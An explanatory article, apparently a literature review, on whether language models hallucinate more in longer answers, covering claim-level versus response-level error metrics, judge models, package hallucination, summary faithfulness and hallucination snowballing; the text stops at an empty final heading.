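# Output length and hallucination in language models, and how to measure hallucination beyond exact match

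## What counts as a hallucination, and three ways to count it

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported. Readers often miss these errors because models write false statements as fluently as true ones. Many users suspect that models hallucinate more the longer they write. Whether this is true depends partly on how we define hallucination and whether we count errors per answer or per statement.

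A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software then adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends, without checking whether the text is true.

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) traces many factual errors to the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, with no labels marking sentences as true or false. A large model masters spelling, which follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow none. A model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can still produce a plausible date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team, it gave three different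 dates, all wrong.

### False claims, unfaithful claims and abstentions

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the text or instructions the user supplied. In an example of unfaithfulness from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. A summary can also be unfaithful by adding claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts, even if they are true.

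A claim can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) found both cases in *AgenticFinBench*, which tested 18 AI agents (language models with tools such as web search) on 230 financial requests. For each claim, they checked whether the agent's own record of searches and calculations supported it and whether outside evidence confirmed it. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of claims were correct but had no support in the record. An agent that copies a wrong figure from a faulty database makes a false claim that its record supports. Zhou and colleagues counted a claim as a hallucination only if the record did not support it and outside evidence refuted it. If they had counted every unsupported claim, between 43% and 91% of the claims they flagged would have been true.

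*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts only claims that lack grounding in a document or in what the model learned in training, and excludes reasoning errors such as a mistake in arithmetic. Published hallucination rates may therefore differ because researchers define hallucination differently.

A wrong answer also differs from an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI's explainer compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind the explainer, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues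 (2025) argue that tests that reward only correct answers encourage models to guess.

### Claims and the terms for scoring them

Short questions like those in SimpleQA call for one fact each. A long answer (several sentences or more) may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so researchers break it into claims. A claim, which many papers call an atomic fact, is a short statement of one checkable piece of information. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: her place of birth, her year of birth and the number of Nobel Prizes she won.

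Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Coverage, also called recall, is how much of the relevant true information the answer contains. An answer consisting of one safe sentence can have perfect precision and almost no coverage, so precision alone can make a model that says very little look better than it is. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart released with GPT-5, shows a mild example. About 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, but gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 compared with 6.8). The number of correct claims is only a rough proxy for coverage, because it doesn't show whether those were the claims the user needed.

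Benchmarks usually check a short answer against a gold answer, or a list of acceptable answers, stored with each question. A mismatch does not prove a hallucination, because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, the answer may be valid but missing from the list.

Long answers rarely have a complete gold answer to compare against, and checking them by hand is slow. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer or claim is correct. Fan and colleagues built one that searches the web and reads the sources a response cites, then compared it with two human annotators on more than 120 claims. On whether a source supported the claim, the judge matched the annotators' consensus 87.9% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 92.5% of the time. Even small errors by a judge can distort the results when false claims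 are rare. If 2% of a model's claims are false, a judge that catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the true ones will give an error rate of almost 4%, nearly double the true rate.

A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer or claim is to be false, often without consulting any outside source. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random false item higher than a random true one. With 10 false claims and 90 true ones, there are 900 ways to pair a false claim with a true one. If the detector scores the false claim higher in 720 of those pairs and there are no ties, its AUROC is 0.8. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

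### The number, the share and the chance of at least one

When the unit is a claim, "this model hallucinates more" can mean three things: it makes more false claims, a larger share of its claims are false, or its answers are more likely to contain at least one false claim.

The arithmetic is easiest if each of an answer's *N* claims has the same probability *e* of being false and the errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely.

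- The expected number of false claims is *Ne*.
- The expected share of claims that are false is *e*, whatever the length. If "false" here includes "unsupported", this is one minus factual precision.
- The chance of at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. Each claim is true with probability 1 − *e*, all *N* are true with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*, and the remainder is the chance that something is wrong.

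With *e* fixed at 2%, the three counts behave very differently as the answer grows:

| Claims in the answer | Expected false claims | Share of claims false | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2% | 33% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 87% |

In this example, going from 5 claims to 50 multiplies the expected number of false claims by ten and raises the chance of at least one from about one in ten to nearly two in three, even though every claim is equally reliable. Only a change in the share of claims that are false would show that length makes each claim less reliable, and it takes experiments to find out whether that share changes.

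Real systems can come close to this arithmetic. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied programs that first retrieve passages from legal texts and then have a language model write an answer from them. Two of the programs used the same model, GPT-4, to answer questions about the European Union's data protection law, and differed only in the retrieval method. Their claims failed at almost the same rate, 2.9% and 3.0%. But one program averaged 13.5 claims per answer and the other 6.9, and the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim was 30.9% for the wordier program and 20.1% for the terser one. Putting the average lengths and error rates into the formula gives about 33% and 19%. A reader who saw only the answer-level figures might conclude that the wordier program was much less careful, when nearly all of the gap comes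 from length. (The formula overshoots where errors bunch together in the same answers.)

Models that are equally likely to make at least one false claim in a response can also differ in how many they make. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports a small test in which Gemini and ChatGPT answered questions about a set of documents. Each hallucinated in 40% of its responses (4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT). Gemini's faulty responses contained 4 hallucinations on average and ChatGPT's 1.5, which comes to 1.6 and 0.6 per response across all responses. The samples are too small to rank the two products, but someone correcting these responses by hand would have had more errors to fix in Gemini's.

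Developers do not always report the same count. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI reported that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers with web search had no errors, and noted that error rates per claim are far lower because most responses contain many claims. In the August update to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company measured both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the response-level rate. The prompts also differ, and some sets consist of conversations that users had flagged for errors, so these figures cannot be read as a trend.

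The measured improvement from one model to another can depend on whether we count errors per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. If the error rate per claim falls by a third, from 3% to 2%, and each answer has 50 claims with independent errors, the chance of at least one error falls from 78% to 64%. That is a drop of only about 19%, because most answers with that many claims still contain an error. The gap could also arise if the newer model gave longer answers.

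### Invented software packages: a ranking that depends on the unit

Choosing a different unit can also change how the models rank. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. This is a security problem as well as a nuisance, because an attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it for the next person who follows the model's advice.

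In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models almost 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026, half for Python and half for JavaScript. Churilov extracted the package names from the responses and looked them up in the two main registries, PyPI and npm. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model wrote it. This method treats each mention of a package as a claim that the package exists.

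| Model | Invented mentions | Share of package mentions | Share of responses with at least one | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response and the fewest invented mentions in total. Some of these gaps could be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini is not reliably worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2 per mention, nor reliably better than Claude Haiku 4.5 per response. But compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it is worse by 0.93 percentage points per mention and better by 0.61 points per response, and both differences are statistically significant.

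Refusals are the main cause. GPT-5.4-mini declined, or returned no usable code, on 31.5% of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't change the share of mentions that are invented, but it lowers the per-response rate by adding a response without an invented package. Dividing by answered prompts alone raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 2.15% to about 3.1% and drops it from first place to third, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

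That correction is rough. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and the prompts it answered may not be typical of the whole set. If it mostly refused the hard prompts, the 3.1% still makes the model look better than it is.

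## How the share of false claims changes with length

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether length makes each claim less reliable. They had GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, write about the same subjects at different lengths, then checked every claim. The share of false claims rose with length, but the number of false claims rose much more.

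### One model at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues asked a model for biographies of 183 people, ranging from famous to obscure, and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, which was about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model always chose its most probable next token, which removed random variation between runs. A program then split each answer into claims and searched for support on Wikipedia and, if it found none, in Google search results.

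| Subjects | Requested words | Factual precision | Share of claims false | False claims, relative to 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 100 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 1 |
| Biographies | 200 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| Biographies | 500 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 8.6 |
| Other subjects | 100 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 1 |
| Other subjects | 500 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 8.2 |

The last column assumes that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words. A 500-word biography then has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and each claim is 1.7 times as likely to be false, so the number of false claims rises about 8.6-fold. The larger number of claims contributes more to this rise than the higher error rate does. If a 100-word biography contains 20 claims, about 1.1 of them are false. A 500-word biography would contain about 9.5 false claims, or 5.5 if the error rate had stayed the same. It would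 also contain about 90 true claims, compared with 19 in the shorter one.

The subject mattered more than the length. GPT-4o's 500-word descriptions of viruses, musical terms and the like were more accurate than its 100-word biographies.

Precision on biographies fell by 2.3 points between 100 and 200 words, but by only 1.7 points between 200 and 500. We can estimate how reliable the added claims are by treating a 200-word biography as a 100-word biography plus another 100 words. If 5.5% of the claims in the first half are false and 7.8% are false overall, then about 10.1% of those in the second half must be false. The same calculation gives 10.6% for the claims between 200 and 500 words. So the first 100 words seem unusually accurate, and later claims are false about twice as often, at a fairly steady rate. These estimates are rough because GPT-4o wrote each biography from scratch instead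 of extending a shorter one.

The checking program also makes mistakes. On a sample of 786 claims, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, so its error rate is larger than the four-point effect in the biographies. A constant error rate would not create a trend, but it would make a real one look smaller. The program may make more mistakes on longer answers if they include more obscure details, because it counts a true detail as false when the detail appears neither on Wikipedia nor in the top search results.

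### Early and late claims in the same answer

Other researchers have looked at where in an answer the false claims fall. Errors can become more common towards the end of each answer without longer answers having a larger share of false claims. This happens if a model tends to make its errors in the last fifth of an answer, whatever the length. If it tends to make them after about the tenth claim instead, longer answers will have a larger share, because more of each answer comes after that point.

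Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. They labelled each claim as supported or unsupported and then measured how cleanly the supported claims came before the unsupported ones. Their semantic drift score tries every way of splitting the answer into a beginning and an end, and keeps the best. For an answer with *N* claims, split after claim *k*:

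drift score = the maximum, over all *k*, of ½ × [(supported claims among the first *k*) / *k* + (unsupported claims among the rest) / (*N* − *k*)]

In the paper's worked example, the best split falls after the eighth claim. 88% of the claims before the split are supported and 78% of those after it are unsupported, so the score is 0.83. An answer with all its true claims before its false ones would score 1.

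Llama 2 70B's biographies scored 0.78 on average, or 0.80 after Spataru and colleagues removed those that were entirely right or entirely wrong. Eight other models, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the drift score uses the best of several dozen splits. If true and false claims came in random order, a split chosen in advance would average 0.5, but the best split would usually score higher by luck. For example, an answer could have 45 claims, 20 of them supported, in random order except that the first is supported. Splitting after the first claim gives 100% supported before the split and 57% unsupported after it, for a score of 0.78. Llama 2 70B had the same average score, and about 45% of its claims were supported. Spataru and colleagues can exclude such lopsided splits by requiring a minimum number of claims on each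 side, and they found that changing the minimum made little difference, but the best split still keeps some of its advantage. The score also barely varied between models whose factual precision ranged from 25% to 54%, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

Spataru and colleagues dealt with this problem by using a permutation test. They shuffled the claims in each biography many times and counted how often a shuffled version scored at least as high as the original. They also scored each shuffled version at its best split, which cancelled out the original's advantage. More than 40% of Llama 2's biographies had a drift score too high to put down to chance, so late errors were a real pattern, though far from universal.

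Neither the drift score nor the relative position of the best split correlated with the length of the biography. In 37% of the biographies, the split fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten correct claims before the first error. Llama 2 often made errors so early that even a short biography would have contained some. The lack of correlation with length is compatible with the GPT-4o experiment, because the drift score measures the order of true and false claims, so two biographies with very different shares of false claims can have the same score.

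### The same facts, asked for separately and together

Later claims may be false more often simply because they concern harder facts. A biography usually gives the person's occupation and nationality before the name of a school or the year of a promotion. One way to hold difficulty constant is to ask for the same fact twice, once alone and once as part of a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduced SLAQ, a benchmark that does this for 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure.

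Ul Islam and colleagues asked 16 open models five short questions on each topic and one long question covering the same five facts. For the Punic Wars, the facts include the dates of the first war and the name of the famous Carthaginian general in the second. The models have 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. A judge model compared their answers with the reference answers.

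Fourteen of the 16 models got more facts right when the questions came separately. The two exceptions were the smallest models, which did badly either way. The facts were the same in both cases, so differences in their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact listed in the question to 30.1% for the fifth. This may be partly because the later facts were harder. A language model wrote the questions from each Wikipedia article, and it may have started with basic facts and moved on to details. Comparing the short questions by position or shuffling the order of the five facts would be the clearest check, but the paper reports neither.

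Its overall figures do suggest that the later facts were somewhat harder. The models got the first fact in the long answers right at least 51% of the time, but most of them answered only 30% to 50% of the short questions correctly. If all five facts were equally hard and coming first in a long answer gave no advantage, the models would have done as well on the short questions as on the first fact.

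SLAQ also counts missing facts as wrong, so the 21-point fall includes both omissions and false claims. The rise in false claims alone may be smaller than 21 points.

### Summaries and answers based on documents

When a model summarizes a document, it has the source text and does not need to recall anything, so the errors are unfaithful claims, which the source does not support. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four models to summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They requested either 100 to 200 words or a longer summary of up to 30% of the document's length. They then divided each summary into five equal parts and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each claim.

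The table shows the long summaries by two of the models.

| Model | Document length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

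Llama's summaries became less faithful towards the end, and Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in its summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. Summaries by GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B also tended to be least faithful at the end. Mistral's summaries showed no consistent decline, and when it summarised documents of 7,000 tokens, the last fifth of its summaries was the most faithful part.

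Summaries do not inherently become less faithful towards the end. Yang and colleagues found that faithfulness dipped in the middle of human-written summaries of news articles and then recovered, while it fell towards the end of Llama's summaries of similar articles.

Llama's results also show that the end of a summary can become less faithful as summaries get longer, even when average faithfulness hardly changes. Its long summaries of 8,000-token documents could be eight times as long as those of 1,000-token documents, and their last fifth was less faithful (0.61 compared with 0.69). The average over all five parts fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. A separate check of the same model's long summaries, with a GPT-4 judge, found 83.3% faithfulness for the shortest documents and 86.8% for the longest, with no steady trend in between. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summary length, because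 the documents changed too.

In a small test in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the same model answered from the same retrieved passages under three styles of prompt, including a concise one and a verbose one, with 50 answers per style. Longer answers were less faithful on all three sets of questions. The correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.56 on SQuAD v2 and about −0.25 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA. With so few answers, the weaker correlations could be due to chance. After adjustment for length, the verbose answers no longer looked less faithful than the concise ones.

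### Results that seem to point the other way

Not every study finds that longer texts are less accurate. Zhao and colleagues cite *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that longer descriptions do not lead to more hallucinations. That paper studies models that describe images, and a hallucination is an object that isn't in the picture. In descriptions of 5,000 photographs, invented objects clustered towards the end, as they did in short descriptions by other models. Zhou, Cui and colleagues concluded that shorter descriptions would not avoid the problem.

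This finding shows where invented objects appear in a description, but not how their share changes with length. They can cluster at the end of short and long descriptions alike even if they make up a much larger share of the long ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) examined the mix of real and invented objects directly and found that as captions grew longer, models added more invented objects and fewer real ones. Neither study tells us much about factual answers in text, because errors in describing a picture may have little in common with errors in recalling a date.

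A large multilingual study is more relevant. The researchers behind SLAQ, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, put about 51,000 questions in 30 languages to 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a detector to mark hallucinated tokens by comparing each answer with a Wikipedia article, and then corrected the count for the detector's own errors:

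hallucination rate = (*P* × tokens marked) / (*R* × all tokens)

Here *P* is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and *R* is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks. If the detector marks 100 tokens out of 1,000, with *P* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.8, then 60 of the marked tokens are hallucinated. Those 60 are 80% of all hallucinated tokens, so the total is 75 and the hallucination rate is 7.5%.

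Longer answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but across the 30 languages, the average length of the answers had almost no correlation with the hallucination rate (−0.05). This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o experiment, but the two studies compared different things. Zhao and colleagues varied the length and kept the model, language and subjects the same. In the multilingual study, the models chose their own length, and they wrote more in the languages they knew best. Better knowledge of a language could have offset any increase in hallucination from writing more. The share of hallucinated tokens can also differ from the share of false claims, since a wordy answer has more tokens per claim.

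One result from the study does suggest that length worsens hallucination in some models. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters hallucinated less than those with 3 billion or fewer, and the gap was wider in longer answers. The study covered only a narrow range of sizes, but if this pattern continues at larger scales, experiments on small models will overstate the effect of length on the best models.

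### Contradictions in long stories

Fiction makes it possible to study much longer texts. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A judge model then searched each story for contradictions, such as a character whose age changes or who forgets a skill. A model can make these errors only after it has written something to contradict. They are not hallucinations in the sense used for factual answers, because a story does not present its events as fact.

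The number of contradictions rose roughly linearly with length. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A straight line that starts near zero means that the number of contradictions per thousand words stays about the same. That rate could have risen with length, because each new sentence can contradict any earlier one, and a story twice as long has about four times as many pairs of sentences that could conflict.

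The models differed by more than length could explain. GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's 1,241. GPT-5 therefore made about a sixth as many contradictions per 10,000 words (0.11 compared with 0.71). These figures are probably too low for every model, since the judge found only 55% of the contradictions that Li and colleagues planted in a set of test stories.

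The contradictions were most common between 40% and 60% of the way through the story, rather than at the end. They usually conflicted with a fact from the first third. Stories may differ from biographies here because a writer introduces most of the characters, dates and places early and has to keep using them.

### Newer models and much longer answers

For recent models, the best evidence on how accuracy varies within an answer comes from tasks where a computer can check every part exactly. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices and predicting the output of code. Overall, the models were more accurate early in their answers than late.

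One task controls for difficulty better than any set of factual questions could, because every item is equally easy. The model replaces each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and the reverse). Accuracy still fell as the answer grew, even after Amit and colleagues adjusted for how much of the earlier answer was wrong, but 95% of this drop came within the first 67 items. Most of the loss in precision in the GPT-4o biographies also came near the start, although the two tasks have so little in common that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

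Part of the overall decline may come from the scoring. The program compares the answer with the correct sequence position by position, so a model that skips one letter is likely to have many of the following letters marked wrong, even if it translates each of them correctly. Amit and colleagues tried a more forgiving comparison, which changed the results on some tasks. More importantly, none of these tasks requires knowledge of the world. The results show that recent models can lose accuracy over a long answer, but they are weak evidence of how often those models would be wrong in a long biography.

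Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of length, because better models may also write more. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that research legal questions, found that models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. It attributes this to capable models happening to write at length. GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the longest, at about 2,320. Much of the extra text consisted of headings, background and undisputed points. Such padding can even raise factual precision, because adding safe statements reduces the share of risky ones.

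So there is good reason to expect the share of false claims to rise with length in current models, as it did in GPT-4o, but not necessarily by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, and the 2026 studies by Amit and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *Legal Research Bench* did not vary only the requested length of a factual answer, as they had. A newer model that makes fewer errors in 100 words might show the same 1.7-fold increase from a lower starting point, or it might have learned enough about most subjects to fill 500 words accurately. A model that searches the web can also look up details that GPT-4o had to recall.

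Current answers are often far longer than 500 words. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks, measured the answers of 12 models in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 23,700 characters, or roughly 4,000 English words, and the other 11 models averaged between 6,500 and 12,300 characters. If claims after the first hundred words are false at a steady rate, as the rough calculation for GPT-4o suggests, the share of false claims would hardly rise between 500 and 4,000 words. If the model instead has to use facts it reproduces less and less reliably as the answer gets longer, the share could keep rising.

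## Why later claims are more often false

GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate after roughly the first hundred words, and researchers have proposed three explanations for this kind of decline. A model may state the facts it knows best first and then have only less familiar ones left. An early error may lead to later ones, because the model reads its own text as it writes and tends to stay consistent with it. Facts may also become harder to recall after a long text, even if everything in it is true. Zhao and colleagues call these explanations facts exhaustion, error propagation and long context.

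One study tested three explanations on biographies written by GPT-4o and concluded that later claims are more often false mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows. Experiments on other tasks have found that early errors can cause many later ones, so the main cause seems to depend on what the model is writing.

### Do errors spread through a biography?

If errors spread, false claims should bunch together. Zhao and colleagues labelled each claim in a biography 1 if it was false and 0 if it was true. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between this series and a copy of itself shifted by *k* claims:

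*r*ₖ = Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₜ is the label of claim *t*, and *x̄* is the share of false claims in that biography. The numerator sums over every pair of claims *k* places apart, and the denominator sums over every claim. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1. It was close to zero and not statistically significant for claims two to eight places apart.

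When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.1 can reflect a large difference in risk. If 9.5% of claims are false, as in the 500-word biographies, about 19% of the claims right after a false one are false, compared with about 9% of those right after a true one. But an effect that lasts for only one claim cannot build up. If each false claim raises the risk of the next one by 10 percentage points and has no other effect, the error rate would rise by only about one point, from about 8.6% to 9.5%, and would level off within three claims, well before the hundredth word.

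Some of the correlation may come from the way a program splits sentences into claims, rather than from errors spreading. One mistake in a sentence can make two neighbouring claims false. If a biography names the wrong university, for example, the claims about where the person studied and where they graduated will both be wrong.

To test cause and effect directly, Zhao and colleagues changed a detail in the first sentence of each biography to make it false, then had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered version. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows factual precision in each part of the biographies.

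| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

After a false opening, the second sentence was half a point less accurate, but the rest of the biography as a whole was slightly more accurate. GPT-4o also made slightly fewer claims in these cases (58.6 compared with 60.4), so it may have left out a few risky details.

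This was a mild intervention. It lowered the precision of the first sentence by only 14 points, so most of the claims in that sentence were still true, and little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. Changing Ford's profession would have been a harsher test, because the films and awards would not fit a different profession.

The shape of the decline also counts against errors that pile up. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which every earlier error adds to the risk of the next step:

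*q*ₜ ≈ *q*ₜ(clean) + *c* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q*ₜ is the chance that step *t* fails, *q*ₜ(clean) is the same chance if all earlier steps were right, and *c* is the effect of each earlier error. If every step is equally hard, with a clean failure rate of *q̄*, each step's failure rate is (1 + *c*) times the previous one's, so *q*ₜ ≈ *q̄*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1). With *q̄* = 5% and *c* = 0.02, the failure rate would be about 7% at the 20th claim, 13% at the 50th and 36% at the 100th.

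Accumulating errors become more frequent at an increasing pace, but in GPT-4o's biographies the error rate roughly doubled after the first hundred words and then hardly changed. The model of accumulating errors is only a rough approximation, and according to the paper, it becomes hard to interpret when some steps are harder than others, as they are in a biography. Errors could still accumulate slightly, but that does not explain the main pattern.

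### Does a long preceding text impair recall?

Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections so that they could vary the text before the claims they scored without changing the subject of those claims. The first section covered either early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words. The second always covered the person's career in about 200 words.

Precision in the career section barely changed when other sections got longer. It went from 92.50% to 92.26% when the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% when the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words.

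These results are also evidence against error propagation. A 400-word opening section would normally contain several more false claims than a 100-word one, yet the career section was not noticeably less accurate after the longer opening.

The experiment did not test a career section with nothing before it. Even the shortest opening section had about 100 words, so the results don't show whether the first hundred words of preceding text affect accuracy. This matters because the biographies in the main experiment lost most of their accuracy between the first and second hundred words.

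### Running out of well-known facts

To test the remaining explanation, Zhao and colleagues kept each answer at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about the same person's career. In the two-topic condition, it covered both in one answer, with 200 words on each, and did this twice, once in each order. Both conditions therefore produced the same total number of words on each topic, but the model had to write more about a topic within each answer in the single-topic condition.

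The two-topic answers were more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.27% with two topics and 86.02% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35% with two and 82.49% with one. In both cases, the share of false claims was about a sixth lower with two topics.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o makes more errors as it goes deeper into a topic, but only indirect evidence that it does so because it runs out of knowledge. A false claim about someone's childhood is more likely to affect later claims about that childhood than claims about a career. Errors that spread within a topic, but not between topics, could also produce this gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine the model's knowledge directly.

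"Exhausted" may also be too strong a word, because later claims may often concern facts that a model can recall in some contexts and not in others, rather than facts it has never learned. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Its 100-word biography gives February 2010, so the model seems to have learned the date but failed to produce it in the longer text. Similarly, most of the small models in the SLAQ experiment answered more questions correctly when the questions came separately.

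### When a model has to defend its mistake

Errors spread much more readily when later statements have to justify an earlier one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Has any US senator represented this state and attended this college? (None had.)
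- Can you get from one city to another using these 12 flights? (You never could.)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any visible reasoning. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 about 17%. Both always went on to justify their wrong answers. GPT-4 claimed, for example, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked it in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

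Zhang and colleagues called this pattern hallucination snowballing. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false when shown them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. In the version Zhang, Press and colleagues published in 2024, Llama 2 70B identified 94%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the correct answer to the check questions was usually "no", so a model biased towards "no" would score well even if it couldn't tell which claims were false.

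The problem came largely from answering first and reasoning afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly did not help.

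Zhang and colleagues expected to see snowballing in open-ended writing too. Zhao and colleagues found very little of it in biographies, probably because the claims in a biography depend less on one another. Any factorization given to support the claim that a prime number is not prime must be false, but the rest of a biography can still be true after a wrong date of birth.

### Corrupting many earlier items

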